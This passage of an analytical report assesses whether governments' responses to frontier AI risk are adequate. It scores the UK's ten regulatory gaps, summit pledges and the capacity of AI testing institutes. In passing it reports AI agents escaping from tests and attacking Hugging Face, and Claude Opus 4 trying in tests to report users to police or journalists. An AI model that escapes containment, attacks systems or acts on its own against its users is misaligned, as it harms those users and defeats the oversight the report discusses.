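The sample explains some of this near-unanimity. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so people who think the subject misguided were unlikely to be invited. Non-response matters less, because even if all 41 people who did not answer had rejected third-party audits, about 54% of those invited would still have agreed. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds a statement, which leaves little time to think about cost. Staff of AGI companies agreed more strongly on average (1.54) than academics (1.16), so support was not limited to people outside the companies.

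To apply the survey to a government, the evaluator has to check whether the law requires each practice. The EU, for example, requires risk assessment for the most powerful models, so that item is at least adopted there. Measures that involve the state directly got less support in the survey. The statement that a company should notify a state actor before deployment had one of the five lowest averages, at 0.9.

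*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, was posted in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and published in *Science* in May 2024. It recommends that regulators protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, and give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. Like aviation companies, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risks within set limits. Governments would also prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary.

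Bengio and colleagues' best-known proposal is that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Progress towards a numerical target is easy to score. A public funder that spends £300 million a year on AI research would need to spend £100 million of it on safety and ethical use, so one that spent £10 million would have met a tenth of the target. But the category includes work on bias and on defences against cyberattacks as well as work on controlling AI, so a funder could improve its score by relabelling existing grants. Bengio and colleagues also give no calculation to support the one-third figure, and say only that it is comparable to spending on capabilities. A funder that spent a quarter of its budget would therefore miss the target, but would not clearly be spending too little.

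Three years later, several panels asked for similar measures. The governor of California released recommendations from four experts on the same day that the British MPs released theirs. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the experts proposed letting state officials shut down a dangerous system if its developer refuses to contain it. They also wanted the state to license auditors, and wanted companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. An Australian parliamentary committee included independent evaluation and deadlines for incident reports among its 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

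Support for incident reporting and outside testing is therefore broad, and it predates the incidents of summer 2026. The three recent panels add less evidence of broad support than their number suggests, because they responded to much the same events and had probably read much of the same research.

Governments had adopted parts of the 2023 list by the end of 2026. California protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires incident reports, and the European Commission can restrict access to a model. No government requires on-site access for auditors from the start of development. The Australian committee's proposal for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" comes close, but it is still only a recommendation.

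### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report does not belong on the checklist because, by design, it makes no policy recommendations. People sometimes cite it as expert advice that governments ignored. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, which governments intended to inform a summit in India. Bengio chairs the project, which may be why people confuse it with the *Science* paper.

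If anything, the 2026 edition makes it harder to be confident about a checklist. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the edition concludes that whether current safeguards will work for more capable systems "is unclear". The experts also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

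An evaluator can still ask whether a government responded to such a finding, perhaps by paying for better tests. But the evaluator is then choosing which response to look for, and it would be wrong to present that choice as the experts' advice.

### Ten gaps in the United Kingdom

The British list is the most useful to work through because it addresses a single government and separates the problems clearly. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Seven of the committee's eleven MPs belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security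 Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit releases and suspend services.

The table scores the ten gaps as of early December 2026 under two rules. The strict rule gives points only for binding measures, while the lenient rule also lets voluntary arrangements and official guidance count as partial.

| Gap | What existed | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Four broad "guardrails" that the prime minister proposed for an international agreement | 0 | 0 |
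| II. Statutory powers for model access | AISI tests models by agreement | 0 | 1 |
| III. Independent verification of safety claims | The same tests | 0 | 1 |
| IV. Controls on training, internal use and containment | Official security guidelines | 0 | 1 |
| V. Safety evidence before release | The same tests, some of them before release | 0 | 1 |
| VI. Mandatory incident reporting | No duty specific to AI; the government has announced an incident response team | 0 | 0 |
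| VII. Power to stop development or release | None; an unused power to make AI regulations, mainly about illegal content | 0 | 0 |
| VIII. Safeguards for irreversible release | No rule specific to open models | 0 | 0 |
| IX. Liability and redress | General law on negligence and defective products | 1 | 1 |
| X. Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 30 | | 2 | 6 |

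Several of these marks are open to argument. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, but that they had not used the power by October. A generous grader might mark gap VII as partial on that basis. The guidelines in row IV come from the National Cyber Security Centre, and 18 countries endorsed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Publishes First Guidelines on Safe AI Development*. They advise developers on protecting their systems but are not binding. For gap VI, data-protection law already requires companies to report many personal data breaches, but an agent can escape from a test without exposing personal data.

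Most of the change in the British score depends on how AISI's testing is counted. If its voluntary access to models counts as partial under gap II alone, the score rises from 2 to 3. Counting the same testing programme under gaps III and V raises it to 5, and counting the guidelines raises it to 6. A minister could then truthfully say that work had begun on six of the ten gaps, while a critic using the strict rule would say two. Under both rules, no gap reaches "adopted".

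There is a good case for giving some credit for AISI, since it tests models before and after release and a government without such a body would be worse off. But the MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports a similar complaint made in July 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, that AISI's technical capacity is disconnected from regulatory action. Because AISI is one programme, it should probably raise the score in only one row, which gives a score of 3 out of 30.

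The score is low partly because MPs compiled the list by looking for what was missing, so the founding of AISI, the main thing Britain had done, could not appear as a completed item. A list drawn up in 2022 would have produced a higher score. The December score is also unfair as evidence that ministers ignored the MPs, because their reply to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until January 2027. Governments have two months to reply to a parliamentary committee. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same deadline for an earlier human rights report. The score is a baseline for judging what ministers do next, and for now it counts against them only on gaps they already knew about, such as access to models.

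### Pledges from Bletchley to the G20

Scoring a government against its own pledges avoids some of these problems, because no panel chose the items and a government that promises something has at least implied that it can do it.

Summit declarations contain fewer promises than their length suggests. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), governments at Bletchley acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers are responsible for safety. A government cannot break an acknowledgement, so an evaluator cannot score those passages. The table lists commitments that an evaluator could check.

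| Date | Pledge | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | Kept: an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| November 2023, Bletchley | Develop national policies based on risk | Partial: binding in the EU and South Korea, but no frontier AI law from the British Parliament or the US Congress |
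| May 2024, Seoul | Ten countries and the EU to link their work on AI safety science | Kept: their safety institutes formed a network in November 2024 |
| May 2024, Seoul | 27 countries and the EU to identify thresholds for severe risk, for discussion at the next summit | Missed: the Paris summit of February 2025 agreed no thresholds |
| 2024, United Kingdom | Binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models | Not begun: no bill |
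| November 2026, Australia | Mandatory safety requirements for frontier companies, with a new regulator | Announced, not enacted |
| November 2026, United Kingdom | A "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20 countries | Not due until the November 2027 summit |

Governments kept their promises to commission research and connect their institutes, but did worse on those that would have committed them to a limit or imposed duties on companies. The missed pledge on risk thresholds is awkward for Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit. Thirty months after the summit, British MPs put missing risk thresholds first on their list of gaps.

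Britain's Labour Party promised AI legislation in its 2024 election manifesto and repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. Ministers later told a Commons committee that they would consult on a law and give AISI a statutory basis, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister answered that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That position leaves room for the separate rules on a handful of frontier developers that the manifesto had promised.

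The newest pledges place few demands on companies. In 10 Downing Street's 1 December statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also promised new international standards from AISI for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Anyone can check then whether AISI has published them, but publication would not oblige companies to follow them.

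Scoring governments against their own pledges rewards those that promise little. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed international guardrails altogether. His administration therefore has few international pledges to break. Changes of government also complicate the score. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden, and Britain signed it under a Conservative prime minister. It seems reasonable to hold a state to its international declarations whoever is in office, and to hold a party to its manifesto.

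### The 9/11 commissioners' report card

Nobody has yet followed up a list of AI recommendations the way the 9/11 Commission followed up its own. The commission, made up of five Republicans and five Democrats, published 41 recommendations in July 2004. After its mandate ended, its members continued as a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. In December 2005 they graded the government and Congress on each recommendation, giving one A-minus, 12 Bs, 9 Cs, 12 Ds, 5 Fs and 2 incompletes. On the usual 4-point scale, the 39 completed grades average about 1.8, a little under a C.

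The commissioners handled pending legislation well. They gave an F for the failure to provide emergency services with enough radio spectrum, and noted that the grade would rise to a C if a bill then before Congress passed. The British gap on incident reporting could carry a similar note, "not begun, adopted if the bill passes", which records the intention without giving early credit for it. The commissioners were also grading their own proposals, so they knew what each one meant and could more easily decide whether a partial measure met it.

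Another weakness was that the commissioners were grading progress on their own recommendations, so they had no reason to ask whether those recommendations had been wise. They gave a B for the new post of director of national intelligence, which Congress had created in December 2004. The grade was based on the existence of the post and its powers, so it could not show that intelligence had improved.

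Congress passed a law in 2007 that carried out many of the remaining recommendations. The report card may have helped, but the Democrats had also promised such a law in the 2006 campaign that won them control of Congress.

The commissioners waited 17 months before grading. On the same schedule, *Guardrails for growth* would be graded in April 2028, but at least one of its recommendations is due earlier. The MPs asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, by mid-February 2027.

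### Experts who advise restraint

All the lists scored so far recommend that governments do more, but other experts have given different advice. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and might miss an "AI goldrush", according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The committee also thought that high-risk models needed mandatory safety tests, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, so both advocates and critics of regulation could quote its findings.

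In May 2024, the Commons committee that was worried about model access supported working through existing regulators, but told the next government to be ready to legislate if those regulators lacked powers, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. Britain followed the first part of this advice. Its record was respectable by the standards of 2024 but looks poor in late 2026, partly because the advice changed after AI agents began to escape from tests.

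Some experts oppose rules aimed at AI models in principle. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's main deep-learning team, opposed a 2024 California bill on frontier models, arguing that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. The governor vetoed the bill. *Law Proofing the Future* favors general rules and judges, which leads to similar advice. The US Congress would get full marks on a checklist item that said "do not create rules for AI models".

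Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, fall between these camps. They write for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They kept only measures that met five criteria, including low cost if the danger proves unlikely and no new regulatory apparatus that someone could easily misuse. The 23 measures include more government visibility into how companies use AI to automate AI research.

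Lists like this help evaluators decide which recommendations belong on the checklist. A government that has not licensed AI training may have rejected contested advice for sound reasons. It has much less excuse for lacking information about what companies are doing, since Bengio and colleagues, the British MPs and the cautious Institute for Progress writers all want it to have more. An evaluator should score the recommendations that such groups share first, and report the contested ones separately, with the advice against them.

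### Selection, reach and effect

The people who appoint a panel or call its witnesses influence its conclusions, though that doesn't make its recommendations wrong. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the British inquiry opened with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and current staff of four AI companies answered them the same day. This was a reasonable way to hear both sides, but people who had left without safety concerns had less reason to appear. In California, the governor who chose the panel is widely expected to run for president and presented its work as a contrast with Trump's.

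Panels with different remits also produce different lists. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, led to 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, which is not one of the ten gaps. A government could therefore close all ten gaps without meeting all of the committee's recommendations.

Experts may also recommend things a government cannot do. The British MPs acknowledge that most of the companies behind the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could not easily pause a training run in California. Gap VII is therefore partly beyond Britain's power to close. A fair checklist would score the power over release separately from the power over training abroad, and count a zero as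 a failure only for the power over release. A panel can also recommend a measure without showing that it would pass a cost-benefit test.

Even a recommendation that a government has fully adopted may achieve little. The value of an independent audit, for example, depends on the auditor's willingness to report bad news. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The California panel responded by asking the state to consider assigning auditors itself. Most checklists would mark an audit recommendation as "adopted" whether the state assigned the auditors or companies chose and paid their own.

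## Scoring against the state capacity available

The capacity standard compares a government's response with what that government could have done with its staff, expertise, money, computing power, legal authority and territorial reach. A checklist can include items that no government could have finished by the grading date. Readiness scores, which tend to rise with national income, make no allowance for capacity. The standard rests on the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. People have no duty to do what they cannot do, and deserve no blame for not doing it. A government can abuse this principle by citing a lack of means that it chose not to provide.

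### Hard limits and soft limits

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of constraint on what can be done in politics. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic, institutional and cultural conditions, only make it less likely, and people can change them over time. Where only soft constraints apply, feasibility is a matter of degree and depends on how likely someone is to succeed if they try.

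A government's chance of succeeding if it tries can be much higher than its overall chance of succeeding. Suppose a cabinet would have a 70% chance of passing a law on AI testing if it tried, but there is only a 5% chance that it will try. A forecaster should put the chance of the law at 3.5%. Someone judging the cabinet should use the 70%, because the cabinet could probably pass the law but is unlikely to try.

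Feasibility also depends on who is acting. The director of a testing institute cannot raise the institute's budget, but the legislature can. A limited budget may therefore excuse the institute but not the government as a whole, so an evaluator has to say which one they are judging.

Most limits on AI policy, such as small budgets, pay scales and missing statutes, are soft, meaning that governments can change them. The clearest hard limit applies to models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once other people have copied the weights, no government can recall the model.

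### What the testing institutes have to work with

The table compares four public bodies that deal with frontier models and one long-established regulator.

| Body | Money and staff | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About $88 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None; tests by agreement |
| US testing institute | $10 million a year from Congress; less than a third of AISI's staff | None; tests by agreement |
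| EU AI Office | $54 million to begin operations; more than 100 experts | The Commission can demand information, restrict models and impose fines |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36 million, spread over five years | None |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Roughly $7 billion a year; well over 10,000 staff | Can keep a drug off the market |

The British, European and Canadian sums come from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The number of AISI's technical staff comes from the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British science ministry.

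Published comparisons of the British and American institutes' funding differ because only some count a federal loan to the American institute (CAISSI, called CAISI for most of 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan, which is $10 million spread over two years, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) excludes it and reports about eight times as much. Agencies usually have to repay such loans within five years, so the American figure without the loan is a better guide to what the institute can rely on.

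The FDA has about 700 times the American institute's budget, but it oversees food, medicines and medical devices from thousands of companies. The institute had testing agreements with five companies, so its budget comes to about $2 million per company. The FDA raises close to half of its money from fees on the companies it regulates, which none of the AI institutes does.

Companies spend far more than any of these bodies. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. At that rate, they would spend the American institute's annual budget about every 16 minutes. Governments don't need to match that total, because most of it went into data centres and testing a model costs much less than building one.

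Government institutes have to compete with AI companies for the same people. The best-paid post in the budget that covered the American institute in fiscal 2025 paid $164,000 a year. In November 2025 a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants experts to join government for limited tours of duty.

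Governments are also short of computing power. Private companies own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's. Britain is expanding its public supply, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says a new AI biosecurity laboratory will also use up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will therefore depend partly on two companies whose models AISI tests.

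Money and staff do not guarantee influence. AISI has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cyber security agency. In July 2026 the government announced that AISI would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the American institute's officials have also begun to report informally to the White House. Some observers argue this could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the findings.

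### Awareness, agility and incident response

Egan and colleagues identify three capacities that the US government needs: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Situational awareness means detecting new AI capabilities and understanding what they imply for national security. Policy agility means changing rules quickly when a risk appears. Incident response means containing an accident or attack and learning from it.

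A main concern about government awareness is that companies share information voluntarily and can be harmed by doing so. Anthropic was criticised for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, in some tests, tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in rival models whose makers had not mentioned it. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

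To improve awareness, Egan and colleagues propose raising the institute's budget to $59.2 million a year. Of this, $34.2 million would pay for 100 staff, at a salary of $190,000 each plus 80% for benefits and overheads. Another $20 million would cover contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million would buy computing power. The arithmetic is correct, but they assume 100 staff rather than deriving the number from a workload. The total is therefore an estimate of what a respectable institute would cost, and the minimum needed to do the job could be higher or lower.

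Their comparison with other countries is also weak because, as they acknowledge, it puts annual budgets beside one-off sums. The gap with Britain is real, but Canada appears to spend more than three times as much as the United States only because its $36 million covers five years, which comes to about $7 million a year.

The evidence suggests that the federal government usually acts slowly but can move quickly in an emergency. An agency typically takes two to three years to write a rule. The White House took 180 days to produce its July 2025 AI plan, and in that time the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. But in March 2020, Congress negotiated and passed its main pandemic relief law in slightly more than a week. Agencies can also skip public comment on a rule for "good cause", and a declared national emergency gives the president access to more than 130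 statutory powers.

Some of these powers fit AI poorly. The power that presidents have used most often requires an emergency that comes at least substantially from abroad, so it is awkward to use against an American company. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report on their models, lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by November.

In 2026 the US government showed that it could act quickly. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after the president's advisers had competed for influence. The testing institute seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. The government therefore had both speed and expertise but did not use them together.

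Egan and colleagues draw lessons on incident response from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created in 2021 to investigate major computer attacks. In its best-known report, the board blamed Microsoft's avoidable errors for a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers read US government email. But the board's members worked part-time, it could not compel companies to give evidence, and it completed only three major investigations. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to issue subpoenas. Britain has taken a step in that direction, with £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents caused by rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

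Egan and colleagues want government to understand AI well enough to write narrow rules. They think the United States would have lost transformative breakthroughs if it had followed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. A critic of over-regulation can accept most of this, since officials who know little about a technology are likely to regulate it badly. Low state capacity can therefore be a reason for lighter rules as well as a failing.

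### One institute, two verdicts

AISI scores differently from the government that funds it. By spring 2026, according to DSIT, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers. It had also built Inspect, a free testing tool that researchers in other countries use. The institute began with about $134 million and later received $88 million for a single year. The total is at most about $220 million, or about $7 million per model, and it also paid for the research and software.

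The number of models tested is a crude measure, because 30 quick tests may achieve less than three thorough ones. The developers' reports offer better evidence. Transformer notes that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American institute found. This comparison probably understates the American work, some of which is secret, but AISI still appears to be good value for money.

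In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The complaint is fair, but the institute could not have ordered xAI to change anything. Ministers and Parliament are to blame for not giving it that power.

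The second verdict is that AISI's budget is far below the maximum worth spending under most published estimates of the danger. Its $88 million a year is about $1.30 for each person in Britain. In the 2025 Spending Review, AISI received £240 million of the £2 billion set aside for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A new unit to invest in British AI companies could receive up to £500 million.

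In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury gives no period for the money, so the annual increase is unclear. Britain was not much richer in October than in June, but the summer's incidents had changed what ministers wanted to fund. This suggests that the government could have afforded more earlier and chose not to spend it.

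The gap between institute and government is even wider in the United States, where an evaluator could reasonably give the institute's technical staff a high grade and the government a low one. Transformer reports that the staff is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. But the government gives the institute about three cents per American a year. The institute has had no permanent director since the summer, and it has stopped publishing its research.

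### Whether low capacity can be an excuse

The main objection to the capacity standard is that governments choose their own capacity. A driver who lets the brakes wear out is still to blame for a crash when the car won't stop. Similarly, a legislature that gives an institute $10 million should not get credit for how much the institute achieved with that budget.

The American budget supports the objection. In the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed "up to" $10 million to the testing institute. The institute's parent agency, NIST, received $1.85 billion that year, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that about $663 million of that went to projects requested by individual members of Congress, more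 than 60 times the institute's maximum.

Some of the limits on the institute had nothing to do with money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told the institute to stop issuing public assessments while they carried out the president's order on frontier models. Publishing a finished report costs almost nothing, so lack of capacity cannot explain the halt in public assessments.

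Choosing a low capacity is not always a fault, however. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. Anyone who thinks the danger is tiny may reasonably think $10 million is enough. The government could still have spent more, so the disagreement is about how severe the risk is.

The reply to the objection is that hiring, legislatures and foreign jurisdiction limit what a government can do in the short run. The $190,000 salary in the CNAS plan is just below the maximum on the main federal pay scale. Extra money would let the institute hire more people at that salary, but not match what OpenAI pays. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would expand the government's authority to hire technical AI experts. A version cleared committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive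 Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, but its sponsors had to reintroduce it in February 2026.

The government could get around the pay scale by using the independent research centres it already funds. These centres, usually run by universities or non-profit organisations, can do secret work and employ their own specialists. A memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes that four of them test models against the classified threshold in the president's June order, at an estimated cost of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the lowest figure is twice the institute's budget, and the extra step would slow decisions.

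Legislative procedure also slows funding. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would give the institute $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million, but Transformer reports that House rules stopped members from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. FedScoop reports that Obernolte withdrew his own amendment because nobody could yet say how much the institute would need.

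Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so a new federal law on frontier AI needs Republican support. Funding for the institute should face less resistance, because the president's fiscal 2027 budget asked Congress to raise it from $11 million to $28 million while proposing a deep cut to NIST as a whole.

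### Putting a date on the excuse

The objection and the reply are both right, but over different periods. An agency cannot change its pay scale this month, for example, but Congress could have changed it over three years. This suggests that a limit excuses a government only until the date by which the government could have removed it, if it had started when it first had good reason to. After that date, the limit counts as chosen rather than fixed.

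An evaluator needs to know when the government had good reason to act and how long it would need to remove the limit on its capacity. For Britain and the United States, November 2023 is a defensible date, because both then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The evaluator can estimate the time needed from how long a similar government took to remove such a limit, or how long the same government took to do something comparable.

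| Limit | Time needed to remove it | Excuse expired |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget for a testing institute | One budget cycle, about a year | Late 2024 |
| Shortage of expert staff | Under two and a half years, as AISI's growth shows | Spring 2026 |
| No legal power to demand access to models | A short statute, about two years | Late 2025 |
| No licensing system for frontier models | A statute, then two to three years of rulemaking: about four years | Not before late 2027 |
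| Training takes place in another country | Not in the government's own hands | Has not expired |

The times in the table are rough estimates that assume ordinary procedure. They are generous to governments, because Congress can move much faster when most members agree, as it did with the pandemic relief law. Even so, by these estimates, neither Britain nor the United States could blame a lack of capacity by December 2026 for a small budget or for having no legal right of access to models. Both could still say that the three years since Bletchley were too short to build a licensing system from nothing.

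The start date is disputable. Someone who thinks there was no good reason to act until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would conclude that none of the excuses in the table had expired by December. On that view, the next budget would be the first fair test of the American government. The rule cannot settle when the danger became clear, but applying it requires both sides to name a date.

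Governments should also use the time they have to expand their capacity. In December 2026, Britain had no law on access to models and no bill before Parliament, so it had not begun to remove that limit. The United States had begun to address its budget limit by requesting $28 million, though the request was late.

### Models developed abroad

Most frontier models come from American or Chinese companies, so nearly every government can say the danger lies outside its borders. The rule gives different results at different stages of a model's life cycle. Britain is a good test case because it has a capable institute but no frontier developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic.

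Britain cannot control AI training abroad. It can only try to persuade the United States or negotiate an agreement, so on this issue it should be judged by how hard it tries.

Britain has been able to test foreign models before release. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had examined Mythos and Fable before they were released, which very few other organisations could do. This access depended on the developer's consent, and the American export controls on the two models suggest that Washington could interfere with it too. Britain could make access a legal condition of selling a model to British customers, so its lack of a firm right of access is partly its own choice.

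The excuse that an AI company is based abroad is weakest when its product is used inside Britain. The Grok images reached British users, and British law already applied to much of what those users and companies did. Ministers say the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Parliament could have passed that law a year or two earlier, since xAI's American headquarters was no obstacle.

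Governments with smaller markets have less power over sales. The EU can bind American developers because few of them want to lose its customers. Even so, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and xAI signed only one chapter, although the legal duties behind the code still apply to both. A company would lose less by leaving the British market, and less still by leaving Canada's. In Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's terms, conditions on sale are less feasible for Canada than for the EU, but not impossible. A fair evaluator would expect less from Canada acting alone, and would ask whether it had tried to act with other countries.

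Models with published weights are the hardest case because no country can recall them, but they are also the easiest to test because anyone can download them. In September 2025 the American institute, working on a budget of about $10 million a year, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones and found the DeepSeek models more expensive and more vulnerable to certain attacks.

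Egan and colleagues note that capabilities first seen in frontier models soon appear in cheaper, foreign or openly published ones. A government that tests frontier models therefore gets some warning of what criminals will be able to use later, and can prepare defences that do not depend on controlling the developer. Britain can fund such defences even when developers are under foreign jurisdiction. Its October budget included £165 million for defences against biological threats and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in national computer systems.

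## Choosing a standard and combining several

Britain gets a different verdict under each of the four standards, and the verdicts are compatible because each standard measures something different. Britain founded a testing institute early by historical comparison, but it has closed none of the ten gaps that MPs listed. It spends less than it could afford, and far less than most estimates of the danger would justify.

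### Which standard answers which question

| Question | Standard that answers it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are people safe enough? | Severity of the risk | Who is at fault if they are not |
| Is this response unusual? | Precedent | Whether the usual response was any good |
| Did the government take advice and keep its promises? | Expert recommendations and pledges | Whether the advice was sound |
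| Who deserves blame or credit? | State capacity | How much danger remains |

Many bad arguments about adequacy use the standard from one row to answer the question in another. The most tempting mistake is to judge safety by effort. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous however hard officials worked to test it. Yet listeners may conclude that the public is protected when a minister truthfully says that a small institute has tested more than 30 models.

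The reverse mistake is to treat danger as proof of negligence. Canadians may face a serious risk from a model trained in California, but this does not show that Canadian ministers were negligent, since they could not have stopped the training.

People misuse precedent to argue both that regulation is adequate and that it is excessive. The EU regulated AI much sooner after its arrival than governments regulated cars, but that does not make Europeans safe. Critics of over-regulation make a similar mistake when they argue that testing AI before release must be excessive because no government required it for ordinary software. A new danger may justify a new kind of rule, and whether AI justifies testing before release depends on the costs and benefits of that testing.

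Some questions need two standards. Someone deciding whether to vote out a government over AI has to know how much danger remains and how much of it the government could have removed. Climate policy has faced this problem for longer.

### How climate raters separate the goal from a country's share

Climate Action Tracker is a research project that rates governments' efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Its *CAT rating methodology* describes two standards. A modelled domestic pathway shows the cuts a country would make at home if the world held warming to 1.5°C at the lowest total cost. A fair share is what the country owes, given its responsibility and its means. A rich country may owe more than it can cut at home, and should then pay for cuts elsewhere. Most developing countries would need outside support to follow their domestic pathway.

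Climate Action Tracker began in 2009 by rating targets against fair shares alone. Its *Redefining climate action* explains why it stopped relying on them alone. Many assessments of fairness would let some countries keep emitting at high levels, but so little of the carbon budget was left that every country had to start decarbonising immediately. A country could therefore do its fair share while the world still missed the climate goal, so a good fair-share rating did not show that the world was safe.

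Each yardstick now has its own ratings, in five categories from "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible" to "Critically insufficient". The tracker translates most categories into the warming that would follow if every country took the same approach, which is more than 4°C for the worst category.

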